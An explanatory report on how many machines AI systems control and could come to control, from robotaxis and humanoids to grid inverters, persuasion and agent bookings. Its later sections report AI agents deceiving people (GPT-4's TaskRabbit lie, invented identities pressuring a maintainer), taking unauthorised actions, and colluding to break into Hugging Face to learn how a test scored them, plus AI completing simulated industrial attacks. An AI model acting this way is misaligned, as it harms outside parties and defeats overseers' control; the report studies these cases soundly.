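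Results on real robots were less consistent. The tests covered eight robot configurations, including single arms, pairs of arms, a wheeled robot and a humanoid. Astra did well at picking objects up from a table, but had difficulty with soft materials, precise contact and long tasks. It could no longer make up for mistakes simply by taking more steps, because a real robot has safety and mechanical limits and has to act in time. Demonstrations were also expensive to collect.

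In a separate prototype benchmark, the simulated world kept changing while Astra was deciding what to do, so its information was sometimes out of date before the robot moved. It also sometimes lost track of the side effects of its actions, such as a fridge door left open. Together, these tests show that a general-purpose model can operate many kinds of robot, but they do not yet show that it can do so cheaply or reliably outside a laboratory.

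### How many humanoids are there?

There are still few humanoids, the robots people most often imagine a general-purpose model controlling. The research firm Omdia put shipments in 2025 at around 13,000, compared with about 7,000 sales in the IFR's sample. Omdia attributed about 5,200 to AgiBot, 4,200 to Unitree and 1,000 to UBTech, all Chinese companies. Unitree itself claimed more than 5,500. Tesla and Figure, the best-known American makers, shipped about 150 each by Omdia's estimate.

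The difference probably comes partly from how counts define a humanoid. Unitree's popular G1 is only about 1.3 metres tall, and some counts include robots with a human-like upper body on wheels. There is no full-year total for 2026 yet, but Unitree's founder said early in the year that he expected to ship 10,000 to 20,000 humanoids.

Even the higher 2025 estimate for humanoids is only slightly above the approximate number of robotaxis in the world, and humanoids do much less paid work. Unitree has earned most of its humanoid revenue from research and education. Other humanoids perform at events, greet customers or work in data-collection centres, where people control them remotely to record examples for training. A robot in such a centre may operate all day without AI choosing its arm movements.

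Humanoid robots have a few documented industrial uses. Figure says its robots loaded more than 90,000 metal parts in about 1,250 hours at a BMW factory in South Carolina. Agility Robotics reported that its Digit robots had moved more than 100,000 containers at a warehouse in Georgia by late 2025. Rivière and Denain add that CATL, a Chinese battery manufacturer, uses humanoids to insert connectors into battery packs and claims 99% reliability. These figures measure output and reliability, not the number of humanoids working.

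Remote operation also makes the count harder, because a video of a robot doing a chore may not show the person controlling it. Rivière and Denain judged that 1X's $20,000 home robot, Neo, did not appear to be acting autonomously when it watered plants in a demonstration. No published total separates humanoids that do paid work autonomously from those that are operated remotely or used for research or display. The available cases suggest that only a small minority do paid work autonomously.

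AI can also run a humanoid without a general-purpose model. Many humanoids use a small trained network to balance and walk, while a person with a handheld controller decides where they go. That network cannot plan beyond the robot's next movements. The GPT-6 Astra tests also used a separate fast controller for the humanoid's leg movements, while Astra directed the task.

### No register of connected machines

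No public register shows how many machines general-purpose models can command. A laboratory or household generally doesn't have to tell anyone when it connects a language model to its equipment. Model developers can see some of the commands that pass through their servers, but they may not know whether a command controls a real machine or a simulation. They know even less about models that customers download and run on their own computers.

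Simple household devices could make up most of the total. Amazon's Alexa+ and Google's Gemini for Home use large language models and can control connected lights, thermostats and door locks. Amazon said in 2025 that it had sold more than 600 million Alexa devices, but that figure is cumulative and mostly covers the devices people talk to, not the equipment they control. Many of those devices also don't use Alexa+. A full count could still include many millions of machines, even if general-purpose models controlled only thousands of robots.

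A register would need separate counts of the machines a model is operating now, those it has permission to operate, and those it could operate if someone connected it. The first two counts can change quickly. Before the 2026 Project Fetch trials, Claude had no connection to the robot dog, but it was able to program the dog within minutes of a researcher plugging in a laptop. The register would also need to record whether a person reviews the model's decisions, as JPL's engineers did, or software carries them out automatically, as in Ginkgo's laboratory.

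## How fast could more machines come under AI control?

Companies can increase the number of AI-run machines by building new ones or by changing the software of existing ones. Building new machines requires factories and parts, so growth by this route normally takes years. New software can reach thousands of vehicles in two weeks, as Waymo's freeway repair did in June 2026, but it can't add a missing sensor or change the law.

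### Doubling times

A quantity that grows by a fraction g every year doubles in this many years:

doubling time = ln 2 ÷ ln(1 + g)

The world's stock of industrial robots grew 9% in 2025. At that rate, it would double in about eight years, but only if factories kept buying more robots every year. The IFR counts a robot as part of the stock for 12 years, so if factories went on installing 603,000 a year, the stock would level off at about 7.2 million, 42% above its 2025 level. For the stock to double by 2033, installations would have to keep rising by about 11% a year, as they did in 2025, but they barely changed between 2022 and 2024. Most of these robots have no learned controller, so AI control in factories could grow much faster or more slowly than the robot stock.

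Waymo has grown much faster from a smaller base. It went from 50,000 paid trips a week in May 2024 to 500,000 in March 2026, according to Oh (2026), in *Waymo’s now serving more than 500,000 paid robotaxi rides every week*. For two figures on different dates, the formula becomes:

doubling time = time elapsed × ln 2 ÷ ln(later figure ÷ earlier figure)

A tenfold rise in 22 months is equivalent to doubling every 6.6 months. Other periods give very different doubling times. The California rows below use the regulator's figures, as compiled by Hubbard.

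| Weekly Waymo trips | Period | Change | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cities | May 2024 to March 2026 | 50,000 to 500,000 | 6.6 months |
| All cities | May 2024 to April 2025 | 50,000 to 250,000 | 4.7 months |
| All cities | April 2025 to March 2026 | 250,000 to 500,000 | 11 months |
| California | September 2025 to September 2026 | up 50% | 20.5 months |
| California | April to September 2026 | up 8% | 45 months |
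| California | July–August to September 2026 | up 24% | about 5 months |

The last row mostly reflects a recovery from a weak summer. The one-year figure is the fairest recent one because it compares the same month in both years. Hubbard also prefers September to the whole quarter, since protests in Los Angeles reduced ridership in the summer of 2025. But California is Waymo's most mature market, so trips may be growing faster elsewhere.

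The choice greatly affects forecasts. Starting from 500,000 a week in March 2026, trips would reach about 6.2 million a week by March 2028 if they doubled every 6.6 months, or about 1.1 million if they doubled every 20.5 months.

The faster rate has already failed one test. It implied that Waymo would reach a million trips a week by mid-October 2026, and the company's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, said in February that she expected to reach a million that year. But in December, UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities* still cited "more than 500,000".

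Waymo's cumulative mileage could also double without any increase in the miles it drives each quarter. El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) reports a rate of 50 million miles a quarter. If that rate stayed constant, the total would double in under a year and a half.

### Factory capacity and missed targets

Waymo buys vehicles and fits them with its own sensors and computers at a plant in Mesa, Arizona. It is expanding the plant to produce tens of thousands of cars a year. Even at 20,000 a year, the plant could equip as many cars in about 12 weeks as Waymo has now. Oh also mentions reports that Hyundai may supply 50,000 cars, about 11 times the current fleet.

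The cost of Waymo's vehicles is falling too. Sam Abuelsamid, an analyst at the research firm Telemetry, estimates that Waymo pays $60,000 to $70,000 for each of its newer Ojai vans, including the driving equipment, and $140,000 to $150,000 for each of its older Jaguars. Waymo's growth therefore probably depends more on permits and demand than on how many cars it can build. In California, its cars drive nearly half their miles without passengers.

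Tesla has installed still more capacity, which its *Q2 2026 Update* (2026) lists as more than 125,000 Cybercabs a year. One year of production at that rate would add over ten times as many robotaxis as exist today. Tesla warns that capacity differs from actual production and names battery packs as the main limit on making more vehicles in the near term.

A finished Cybercab may also go unused. Tesla said in October that customers might receive some by the end of 2026, but Dow (2026) points out in *Tesla wants to sell you a useless car with no steering wheel* that buyers would not be able to use them at all.

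Companies have often missed their targets for driverless vehicles:

| Target | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Tesla, 2019: over a million robotaxis on the road in 2020 | Paid service began in June 2025 with 10 to 12 supervised cars |
| Tesla, mid-2025: robotaxis for half the US population by the end of that year | Tesla cut the goal to 8 to 10 cities, and had seven by July 2026, one of them with safety drivers |
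| Tesla, April 2026: unsupervised driving in customers' cars, "probably" in the fourth quarter | In October, Tesla said around the second quarter of 2027 |
| Waymo, February 2026: a million weekly trips in 2026 | No announced figure above "more than 500,000" |

Tesla's second estimate for customers' cars came six months after its first, and it put the expected date about six months later. A forecaster could reasonably treat such dates as the earliest possible, though past delays don't prove that the technology will never work.

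Plans for humanoids need the same caution. The investment site Longport reported that Tesla had delayed the start of its Optimus production line, which it now expected before the end of 2026. In July 2026 Tesla was still installing the line in California, and it planned to use the first robots to collect training data. Those robots would count as production before they did any paid work. Unitree has a better record of delivery, and its 2026 forecast is two to four times its 2025 total.

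### Making existing cars driverless

Tesla is the best test of converting machines by software, because it can update millions of cars remotely. In 2016 it announced that every car it was making had the hardware for full self-driving. On an earnings call in October 2025, Elon Musk said Tesla had millions of cars that "with a software update become full self-driving cars", according to AlphaStreet's transcript.

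How many cars an update could convert depends on which limits apply.

| Tesla cars, mid-2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| All cars ever delivered, including those since scrapped | 9.7 million |
| Cars delivered since the start of 2024, nearly all with the newer AI4 computer | about 4.3 million |
| Cars with an active Full Self-Driving purchase or subscription | 1.48 million |
| Customers' cars that may drive without supervision | 0 |

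The group of 1.48 million, which includes some cars with older computers, grew by 56% in a year. At that rate, it doubles about every 19 months. But Tesla says the software requires active supervision and "does not make the vehicle autonomous".

Roughly half of the cars Tesla has sold have its older HW3 computer, which the company has acknowledged can't support unsupervised driving. A software update can't turn these cars into driverless taxis, even if their owners paid for that capability. Owners asked when they would learn whether they could get a free upgrade, but Lambert (2026) reports in *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call* that the company passed over the question while answering less popular ones.

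Musk says AI4 is enough, but this is unproven across a large fleet. Tesla's cars rely mainly on cameras, while Waymo's also use radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. A driverless car also has to cope when a camera is dirty or a computer fails, because nobody is there to take over. Tesla would have to show that the cars it has already sold have enough backup equipment to handle such failures.

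The safety figures for supervised driving don't settle the question either. *Tesla FSD v15 starts rolling out in US* (2026) reports Tesla's claim that version 15, released to the first customers in November, improved the rate of critical interventions 25-fold. Tesla hasn't defined a critical intervention or given the starting rate. Suppose drivers previously had to intervene once every 1,000 miles. The new rate would be once every 25,000 miles, so an owner who drove 12,000 miles a year might go two years without having to intervene. But if 1.48 million such cars drove without supervision, they would still have about 700,000 dangerous moments a year with no driver to deal with them.

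Liability gives Tesla a reason to go slowly. A person who is supposed to supervise the car usually bears at least part of the responsibility for a crash. Without that person, Tesla would probably bear much more of it. Tesla reports one major collision per 6 million miles with the software engaged. At that rate, 1.48 million cars each driving 12,000 miles a year with the software engaged would have about 3,000 major collisions a year. Other drivers would cause many of them, but Tesla could still face thousands of claims, and the rate might be higher with nobody supervising.

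Permission also varies by place. Tesla runs some of its own robotaxis without supervision in Texas and Florida, but its Bay Area service uses safety drivers. By July, five European countries had approved Tesla's supervised driving software. Tesla renamed it "Tesla Assisted Driving" in Europe because of German objections to the name "Full Self-Driving", according to *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback* (Lambert, 2026).

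Tesla's current plan is much narrower than Musk's claim about millions of cars. UA.News' *Tesla names timeline for unsupervised FSD launch in the US* (2026) reports that owners could add their cars to a Tesla-managed network, but the cars could drive unsupervised only within Tesla's robotaxi zones. These zones cover mostly slower roads in parts of a few cities. Tesla's robotaxis had driven nearly 2 million unsupervised miles by the end of September, about as far as Waymo's fleet drives in half a week.

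However, if just 1% of Tesla's AI4 cars joined the network, they would add 43,000 driverless vehicles, more than four times the present worldwide total. The number of driverless cars might therefore grow slowly for years, then jump when a regulator or an insurer agreed to a conversion. It could fall just as quickly if Tesla or a regulator withdrew permission.

### Reprogramming factory robots

Factory robots are in some ways harder to convert than cars. Binder (2026) explains in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that industrial arms have long been precise and strong enough for skilled work, but people had to program every motion in advance at great expense.

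The rest of the workstation is also built for repeated movements. A robot that welds car doors usually works with a fixture, a frame that clamps each door in the same position. Replacing the robot's program with a trained model would gain little, because the fixture has already removed the variation that the model could handle. To make the robot more flexible, the factory might need cameras, a different gripper and a control box that accepts live commands. It would also need a new safety assessment, since the arm would no longer repeat the same movements.

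If each conversion took an engineer two weeks, converting all 5 million industrial robots would take about 200,000 engineer-years. AI could shorten the programming, as Claude did with the robot dog, but people would still have to fit the cameras and move the clamps.

The easiest machines to bring under AI control are those that already take routes or settings from a central program, such as Amazon's warehouse vehicles, cooling plants and home batteries. A company could let a trained model choose those instructions without modifying the machines themselves.

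### Robots that build robots

The growth rates so far assume that people continue to do most of the building. In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Davidson and Hadshar, of the research organisation Forethought, drop this assumption and describe three stages that could follow once AI can do all human cognitive work.

In the first stage, AI directs human workers. For example, a worker with little training could repair a machine by following an AI's instructions through a headset. Davidson and Hadshar think better direction could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. The number of AI-run machines might rise only modestly at first, although AI would make far more of the decisions in factories.

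In the second stage, robots replace the human workers and build more robots and factories. Together, these could reproduce themselves about once a year with current physical technology. The much more speculative third stage involves microscopic machines that could copy themselves within days or weeks.

Davidson and Hadshar expect this to start later and go more slowly than improvements in AI itself. They estimate that AI algorithms double in efficiency every year or less, while robot technology takes one to four years. A company can run millions of copies of an AI soon after training it, but it would need years to build millions of robots.

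Damon Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, has examined the second stage in more detail. He uses US government tables that record what about 400 industries buy from one another, along with data on their equipment. In simplified form, the calculation finds the growth rate g that satisfies this equation:

x = Ax + (g + δ)Bx

Here x lists the yearly output of each industry. Ax is the materials and energy that the industries use up, and Bx is the equipment and buildings they need. A fraction δ of that equipment wears out each year. All output left after replacing materials and worn-out equipment goes into expansion.

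With only one product, the equation becomes g = (1 − a) ÷ b − δ. Suppose every dollar of yearly output requires 50 cents of materials (a) and 60 cents of equipment (b), and 5% of the equipment wears out each year. Then g is 0.5 ÷ 0.6 − 0.05, or about 0.78 a year, and output would double in about 10.6 months. These figures are invented to match Binder's result in *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*. Binder gets 0.788 from the real tables, assuming that factories run as hard as they would in a national emergency.

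Today's economy grows much more slowly because people consume most of its output and new factories need workers. Binder assumes that computers and $30,000 robots replace those workers. A robot that did the work of a $30-an-hour employee around the clock would produce about $263,000 of labour a year, so it would pay for itself in six weeks.

That calculation relies on the robot working as well as a person. A robot a tenth as productive would earn about $26,000 a year, less than its purchase price. Binder does not claim that robots as capable as people exist, and he says current AI is not close to the general intelligence his argument requires.

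### Materials, energy, maintenance and permits

Binder's model can test some of the common objections by changing the inputs.

| Change to the model | Doubling time of output |
|---|---|
| None | about 10.6 months |
| Mines for copper and similar metals need two to three times as much equipment | about 11 months |
| Machines wear out in proportion to use | about 11 months |
| People consume half the output | 20 months |
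| Industry stops using fossil fuels | closer to two years than one |
| Factories adopt methods chosen for speed | four to eight months |

The last row comes from *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3*. Worse ores have little effect because mining is only about 1% of output. Oil is a bigger problem, since building the equipment for an economy four times as large would use up most of the remaining reserves. Industry would have to replace oil with electricity or other fuels.

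Mining is also slow, which matters more than its cost. A new mine can take three years to build. If output doubled every year, an economy would be eight times larger by the time the mine opened, so planners would have to start mines long before anyone needed them. Binder allows for construction delays and still calculates a doubling time of well under two years, but this assumes that robots working day and night could finish most buildings in three to six months.

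Readers of Part 1 also questioned the supply of advanced chips, whose factories are complex and slow to build. Binder thinks chips make up too little of the economy's equipment to hold it back, but says he hasn't investigated this in detail. He is less worried about maintenance, because wear has little effect in the model. The harder question is whether robots could diagnose and repair unfamiliar faults, as the model assumes.

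The one-year doubling time applies to an economy already concentrated on machinery, metals and construction, while the present one mostly provides services and consumer goods. Energy is the strongest physical constraint. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* finds that energy production could not double within the first two years after full automation, even if people reinvested everything they could. Binder's more realistic estimate is that electricity production would take about four years to double and another two to double again. Solar power may be slower still. Binder agreed with a reader who objected that four hours of battery storage would not make it reliable.

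At first, robots could multiply faster than electricity, because existing factories could switch to making them. Humanoids use parts similar to those in cars, and carmakers already build tens of millions of vehicles a year. Binder suggests that robot production could rise from almost nothing to tens of millions within a few years.

The effect of permits is harder to model. Binder argues that regulation would delay the build-out but not stop it, because a state or country that allowed robots would become much richer than its neighbours. That may be true over decades, but the delay matters over shorter periods. If the number of machines doubles every year, a three-year delay leaves one-eighth as many at a given date. Waymo's experience also shows that a regulator can restrict machines that have already driven hundreds of millions of miles.

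Calculations like these show what might be possible if AI could replace human labour, but not how likely that is. Someone who shared Moorhouse's podcast *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026) on the Effective Altruism Forum made the same criticism of Binder's work. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) gives, with low confidence, about even odds of widespread automation and explosive growth this century. It defines explosive growth as at least 30% a year, which would double the world economy every 2.6 years.

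The robot statistics show no sign of such growth yet. To double the number of industrial robots in a year, factories would have to install more than 5 million, over eight times as many as they installed in 2025.

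## What can an AI with only digital access make happen in the physical world?

An AI system with only a computer and internet access can still affect the physical world. It can send commands to networked equipment, or persuade, pay or instruct people to act. It can also place orders or make bookings that cause someone else's machines to operate. None of this requires anyone to build a robot or install a learned controller, so the growth rates of robotaxis and factory robots are a poor guide to how much AI can do this way.

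The evidence is uneven. Network attacks have damaged equipment for more than 15 years, but people carried them out, not AI systems. The best experiments on persuasion are large and careful but involve small sums of money. Hardly anyone has measured what AI systems order and book.

### Equipment on networks

Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010 that most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, destroyed an estimated 1,000 centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant. In December 2015, hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine for up to six hours. The utilities restored power partly by sending crews to operate switches by hand. Both attacks took skilled people months or years to prepare, and neither is known to have involved AI.

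Waterfall Security's *2026 OT Cyber Threat Report* (2026) counts 57 publicly known attacks with physical consequences in heavy industry and critical infrastructure in 2025, down from 76 in 2024. The company, which sells protection for industrial networks, attributes most of the drop to temporary changes in ransomware. Attacks by states and political activists doubled.

A cyberattack can have "physical consequences" without breaking any machinery. One attack that Waterfall Security highlights stopped production at the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover for about five weeks, because the factories could not work normally without the company's computer systems. An intruder who reaches only the office network can therefore stop thousands of machines without sending a command to any of them.

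Attacks that damage machinery are much rarer. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) summarises a review by the security company Kaspersky of roughly forty attacks on industrial organisations in the second quarter of 2026, only a handful of which reached the machinery. In one, an intruder destroyed the compressors of a refrigeration system at an Israeli food producer, and engineers spent most of a week rebuilding it. The article argues that the attacker's knowledge of the equipment mattered more than nationality or motive.

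Access may be easier to get than that knowledge. In 2024 the internet-scanning company Censys found more than 145,000 industrial control services exposed to the public internet in 175 countries, over a third of them in the United States. These services responded to a scan, but an outsider could not necessarily command all of them. Some only report readings, and others belong to office buildings. The count also leaves out equipment that an intruder could reach through a company's internal network or a manufacturer's servers, so the number an attacker could control may be higher or lower.

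If knowledge is the main obstacle, general-purpose AI could matter a great deal, because it can explain unfamiliar equipment to a novice or use that knowledge itself. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that an AI model completed the institute's simulated attack on an industrial network for the first time in spring 2026, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. The network was undefended.

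Commercial tests have found similar results. AI models achieved all eight objectives that the consultancy Booz Allen set them on an isolated copy of a factory network, according to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (2026). In the last test, a model moved a robotic arm. The rules required a person to approve any physical action, so the test showed what the models could do with permission. The security company Frenos reported that three leading models produced workable plans for attacking water and power systems in about 90% of attempts. But Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts* adds that the models were given information, sometimes left out critical steps, and sometimes assumed access they did not have. Both companies sell security services and benefit from concern about such attacks.

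Evidence from real attacks is weaker. In January 2026 somebody used Claude in an attack on a Mexican water utility, but failed to reach the equipment's controls. Other attacks in 2026 did cause physical harm. Over about six months, attackers disrupted water and wastewater utilities in at least seven US states, causing flooding and loss of pressure, and put a British gas-turbine plant out of action for four days. Help Net Security notes that nobody has publicly attributed any of these incidents to AI. The lack of attribution is weak evidence that AI played no part, because investigators can often see what an intruder did without knowing whether a person or a model worked out how to do it.

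### Europe's solar inverters

Solar panels produce direct current, and an inverter converts it to the alternating current that the grid uses. Many inverters connect to the internet so that the manufacturer, an installer or a service company can monitor and update them. Large solar farms usually have professional operators who control this access, but households with rooftop panels usually do not, and the manufacturer may be able to change a household inverter's settings without involving the grid operator.

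SolarPower Europe's *Solutions for PV Cyber Risks to Grid Stability* (2025), which the consultancy DNV wrote for the industry association, estimates how much generating capacity each manufacturer could affect. DNV took the inverters shipped to Europe from 2015 to 2023, about 350 GW in total, and assumed that each manufacturer could reach 70% of its own:

capacity within reach = capacity shipped × 0.7

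| Manufacturer | Shipped to Europe (GW) | Within reach at 70% (GW) |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei | 114 | 80 |
| Sungrow | 54 | 38 |
| SMA | 30 | 21 |
| SolarEdge | 25 | 18 |
| GoodWe | 17 | 12 |
| Fronius | 17 | 12 |
| Growatt | 13 | 9 |

DNV concludes that seven manufacturers could each manipulate more than 10 GW. The rounded shipment figures support only six, with Growatt just below the threshold, but the 70% assumption adds much more uncertainty. If manufacturers could reach only half of their inverters, four would still exceed 10 GW.

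These figures also describe the inverters' maximum output. Some of the equipment may be in storage or out of service, and solar panels produce nothing at night. An attacker could interrupt far more generation at noon in June than on a winter afternoon.

The effect on the grid is harder to estimate. According to SolarPower Europe's summary of the study, *New report* (2025), an attack on 3 GW could have significant implications for Europe's grid, and over a dozen manufacturers control well above that. But the study itself found the grid quite resilient to a sudden loss of generation. When two French nuclear reactors disconnected in 2023, Europe lost 2.66 GW at once. The grid's frequency fell from 50 hertz to about 49.88, still well above the level at which the grid automatically cuts off customers.

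DNV was more worried about rapid changes in voltage, which might cause protective equipment to disconnect other power plants and start a cascade. It could not test this on a real grid. SolarPower Europe has kept the detailed simulation results confidential for security reasons, so outsiders can't check how DNV arrived at the 3 GW threshold.

The German broadcaster DW quotes Christoph Podewils of the European Solar Manufacturing Council, whose members compete with Chinese suppliers, as putting the threshold higher, at about 10 GW. DW also reports that a handful of Chinese manufacturers supplied the hardware for more than 220 GW of Europe's solar capacity. No one is known to have used Chinese-made inverters to shut down part of a European grid.

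Inverters usually follow conventional rules, so none of this capacity belongs in a count of AI-run machines. An AI could affect it only by gaining the access that a manufacturer or service company already has, either through hacking or because the company gave the AI that access for its work. DNV's study covers both kinds of risk, hacking and deliberate misuse by a manufacturer.

Governments have begun to restrict this access. Lithuania began limiting remote control of inverters in May 2025 and extended the rules to existing installations a year later, according to the International Energy Agency. New European restrictions in 2026 cover suppliers from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, of which only China is a major manufacturer of inverters. Such rules reduce the number of organisations that can send commands to a large share of the grid, whether a person or an AI sends them.

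### People who act for an AI

An AI that can get people to do physical tasks does not need a robot. A person can open a locked cupboard, carry a box upstairs and repair a pump, all of which remain difficult for robots. In a safety test before the release of GPT-4 in 2023, the model asked a worker on the odd-jobs website TaskRabbit to solve a puzzle designed to keep out automated programs. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 replied that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle. Researchers had helped the model use the website, so the test is stronger evidence that it could deceive someone than that it could act on its own.

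In Anthropic's Project Vend, a model directed people's physical work for longer. Claude ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025, choosing the stock, setting prices and dealing with customers by text message. It could not move goods itself, but it could ask staff at Andon Labs, the company behind the butter-delivery tests, to restock the shelves for an hourly fee.

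Claude ran the shop badly. It sold metal cubes at a loss, gave discounts to almost anyone who asked, and told customers to pay into an account it had invented. The shop's value fell from $1,000 to less than $800. Newer models did better in a second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, and mostly stopped making weekly losses. The project doesn't show how often strangers would have cooperated, because the people who carried out Claude's requests had agreed to take part, and Andon Labs also played the role of wholesaler in the first phase.

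A commercial version, RentAHuman, appeared in February 2026. AI agents (AI systems that can take actions with tools, for example by running code or sending messages) can use the website to hire people for errands and other in-person tasks. RentAHuman soon claimed a very large number of sign-ups, but these are people willing to work, and there is no reliable count of the jobs that agents have commissioned without a human customer behind them. A reporter for Wired magazine who offered his services on the site found that the jobs were largely publicity for AI companies. Taxi and delivery apps are far larger and already direct millions of drivers and couriers, though their software has a narrow job and workers can usually decline a trip.

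The strongest evidence on persuasion comes from a fundraising test. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) recruited 18 professional canvassers from a British company that had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children. The canvassers earned £140 an hour and could win prizes of up to £1,000. They competed against Claude Opus 4.6, which the researchers had told to give concrete facts about what a donation would achieve.

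The researchers randomly assigned 2,888 people to a text conversation with Claude, a conversation with a canvasser, or a chat about something unrelated. The persuasive conversations typically lasted about ten minutes. Each participant then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children. Compared with the unrelated chat, Claude raised the average donation by 21.3 pence, more than three times the canvassers' 6.6 pence. The difference is much too large to be due to chance.

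The stakes were low, however. Claude's 1,528 conversations raised only about £325 more than the same number of unrelated chats would have. Participants had joined a paid study, were giving away money they had just earned, and had good reason to trust a well-known charity. The canvassers also could communicate only in writing. Persuading a stranger to enter a substation or post a suspicious package would be much harder.

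The same researchers' experiments on political opinions suggest that the advantage comes from the length and speed of AI messages. Claude and other models changed people's views more than champion debaters did, and they wrote messages more than five times as long with almost no delay. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted its effect better than the number of accurate claims. An AI's advantage might therefore be smaller in a phone call or with somebody who reads only the first line of a message.

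The effects also faded. About four and a half months after the fundraising conversations, the researchers found no effect on a new donation. This matters less for a physical task than for a political campaign, because a courier needs to agree to a delivery only once, while a campaign needs people to keep their new opinion until they vote.

People can also refuse an AI's requests. AISI ran a cyber-security challenge 122 times with several models and found that agents took unauthorised actions against real people and organisations on the live internet in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented online identities to press the person in charge to accept it. That person noticed the problem and rejected the code. Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where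 Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried* quotes AISI as finding no evidence that any of the actions caused real-world harm.

One refusal protected the software project because all changes had to go through one careful person. An agent looking for somebody to run an errand could contact thousands of people and would need only one to agree. If one person in 1,000 would accept an odd request, an agent that wrote to 3,000 people would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one:

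chance of at least one acceptance = 1 − (1 − 0.001)^3000 ≈ 0.95

The calculation assumes that people decide independently, that no email provider blocks the messages, and that nobody reports them. Hackenburg and colleagues similarly point out that an AI, however persuasive, first has to get past the identity checks and filters that control who can contact whom.

### Orders and bookings

Many businesses will move or make something for anyone who fills in a form and pays. When someone orders from an online shop, a warehouse robot can fetch the shelf, a worker can pack the box and a van can deliver it. A machine shop may cut a metal part from a drawing that arrives by email. A passenger can summon a two-tonne driverless car with an app. The customer decides what these machines are used for, where the goods go and when, but does not control the machines themselves.

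Two incidents show that bookings alone can have unwanted physical effects. In September 2022, false orders sent dozens of taxis to the same part of Moscow, causing a traffic jam. In July 2025, about 50 people ordered Waymo cars to a dead-end street in San Francisco as a prank, and Waymo temporarily stopped offering rides nearby. People were responsible for both incidents, but AI agents can easily make bookings too. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) mentions restaurant reservations as an example of the small, clearly defined tasks that people already give to agents.

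There is no good estimate of how many orders agents place or how much physical work those orders lead to. Shops record the account and the payment card, which may belong to a person even if an agent chose the goods. Some software also orders supplies by fixed rules when stocks run low, so a count of automatic orders would include many that involve no AI.

An agent using this route can order only what a business offers, and it needs money and an address. Sellers of dangerous chemicals and some other goods also ask who the customer is, and couriers refuse certain packages. These checks are weaker when each order is harmless by itself, as in Moscow, where any one of the taxi bookings would have looked ordinary. A business can usually cancel a suspicious order, but only if a person or program notices it before dispatch.

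### How often agents act without a person

Anthropic's study also estimates how often agents act without human involvement. It covers 998,481 randomly chosen tool calls from late 2025 and early 2026, all made through the interface other companies use to build products on Claude. A tool call is a single action, such as running a program, looking up a record or sending a message.

| Feature of the tool call | Share |
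|---|---|
| The agent appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions | 80% |
| A human appeared to be involved in some way | 73% |
| The action appeared to be irreversible | 0.8% |

The last figure amounts to about 8,000 actions in this sample alone. Anthropic does not say how many tool calls it handles in a day, so outsiders can't convert the percentage into a daily total. Anthropic's example of an irreversible action is sending an email to a customer, which is usually harmless, so the percentage doesn't measure how often actions do damage.

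A digital action can also be reversible when its physical result is not. An agent that raises a freezer's temperature can lower it again, but the food may already have spoiled. The study does not measure the share of actions with irreversible physical consequences, which could be higher or lower than 0.8%.

The figure for human involvement is an upper limit. Claude classified the tool calls, and when Anthropic's staff checked a sample, they found it sometimes reported a human where there was none. So at least 27% of the calls, or about 270,000, had no human involved. Involvement fell from 87% for the simplest tasks to 67% for the most complex, probably in part because approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows. However, some agents may have had a human reviewer at a later stage who did not appear in the data.

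Few of the actions involved physical equipment. Nearly half were software engineering, and no other field made up more than a few per cent. One group of calls were for moving containers of metallic sodium and other reactive chemicals in a laboratory. Claude gave this group an average risk score of 4.8 out of 10, among the highest in the study, but a low score for autonomy. Anthropic could not tell whether such actions took place in a real laboratory or a simulation.

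As people gain experience with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, they also tend to shift from approving its actions to monitoring them. New users let it act without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and those with around 750 sessions do so more than 40% of the time. The experienced users interrupt it more often too, in about 9% of turns instead of 5%. This approach suits software, where a programmer can usually restore an earlier version. It would be riskier with a delivery van or a chemical plant, where a person who steps in a minute late may be unable to prevent harm.

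### The Hugging Face intrusion

The best evidence of how many agents can act together comes from July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the incident. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. Around 700 of the agents took part in the attack.

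The agents averaged nearly 60 messages or files each. Some agents assigned work to others, and together they did things that one agent probably could not have. Their main aim seems to have been to find out how an automated test would score them. They had no known aim of damaging anything outside a computer.

The numbers measure coordination better than reach. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in the experiments, so only a few per cent joined the exchange, and the 700 who attacked all had the same target. But nobody had to recruit or train them. Once the attack was under way, more than 90% of the 533 agents then active on the message board joined it, most quickly. They recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but took part because they thought it would help the group.

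All of these agents ran on OpenAI's computers, so the company could stop them in a way that a victim of the attack could not. A fleet operator can restrict its cars in a similar way. An agent that has hired a courier or ordered a machine part is harder to stop completely, because switching off the agent does not recall the courier or cancel the order.

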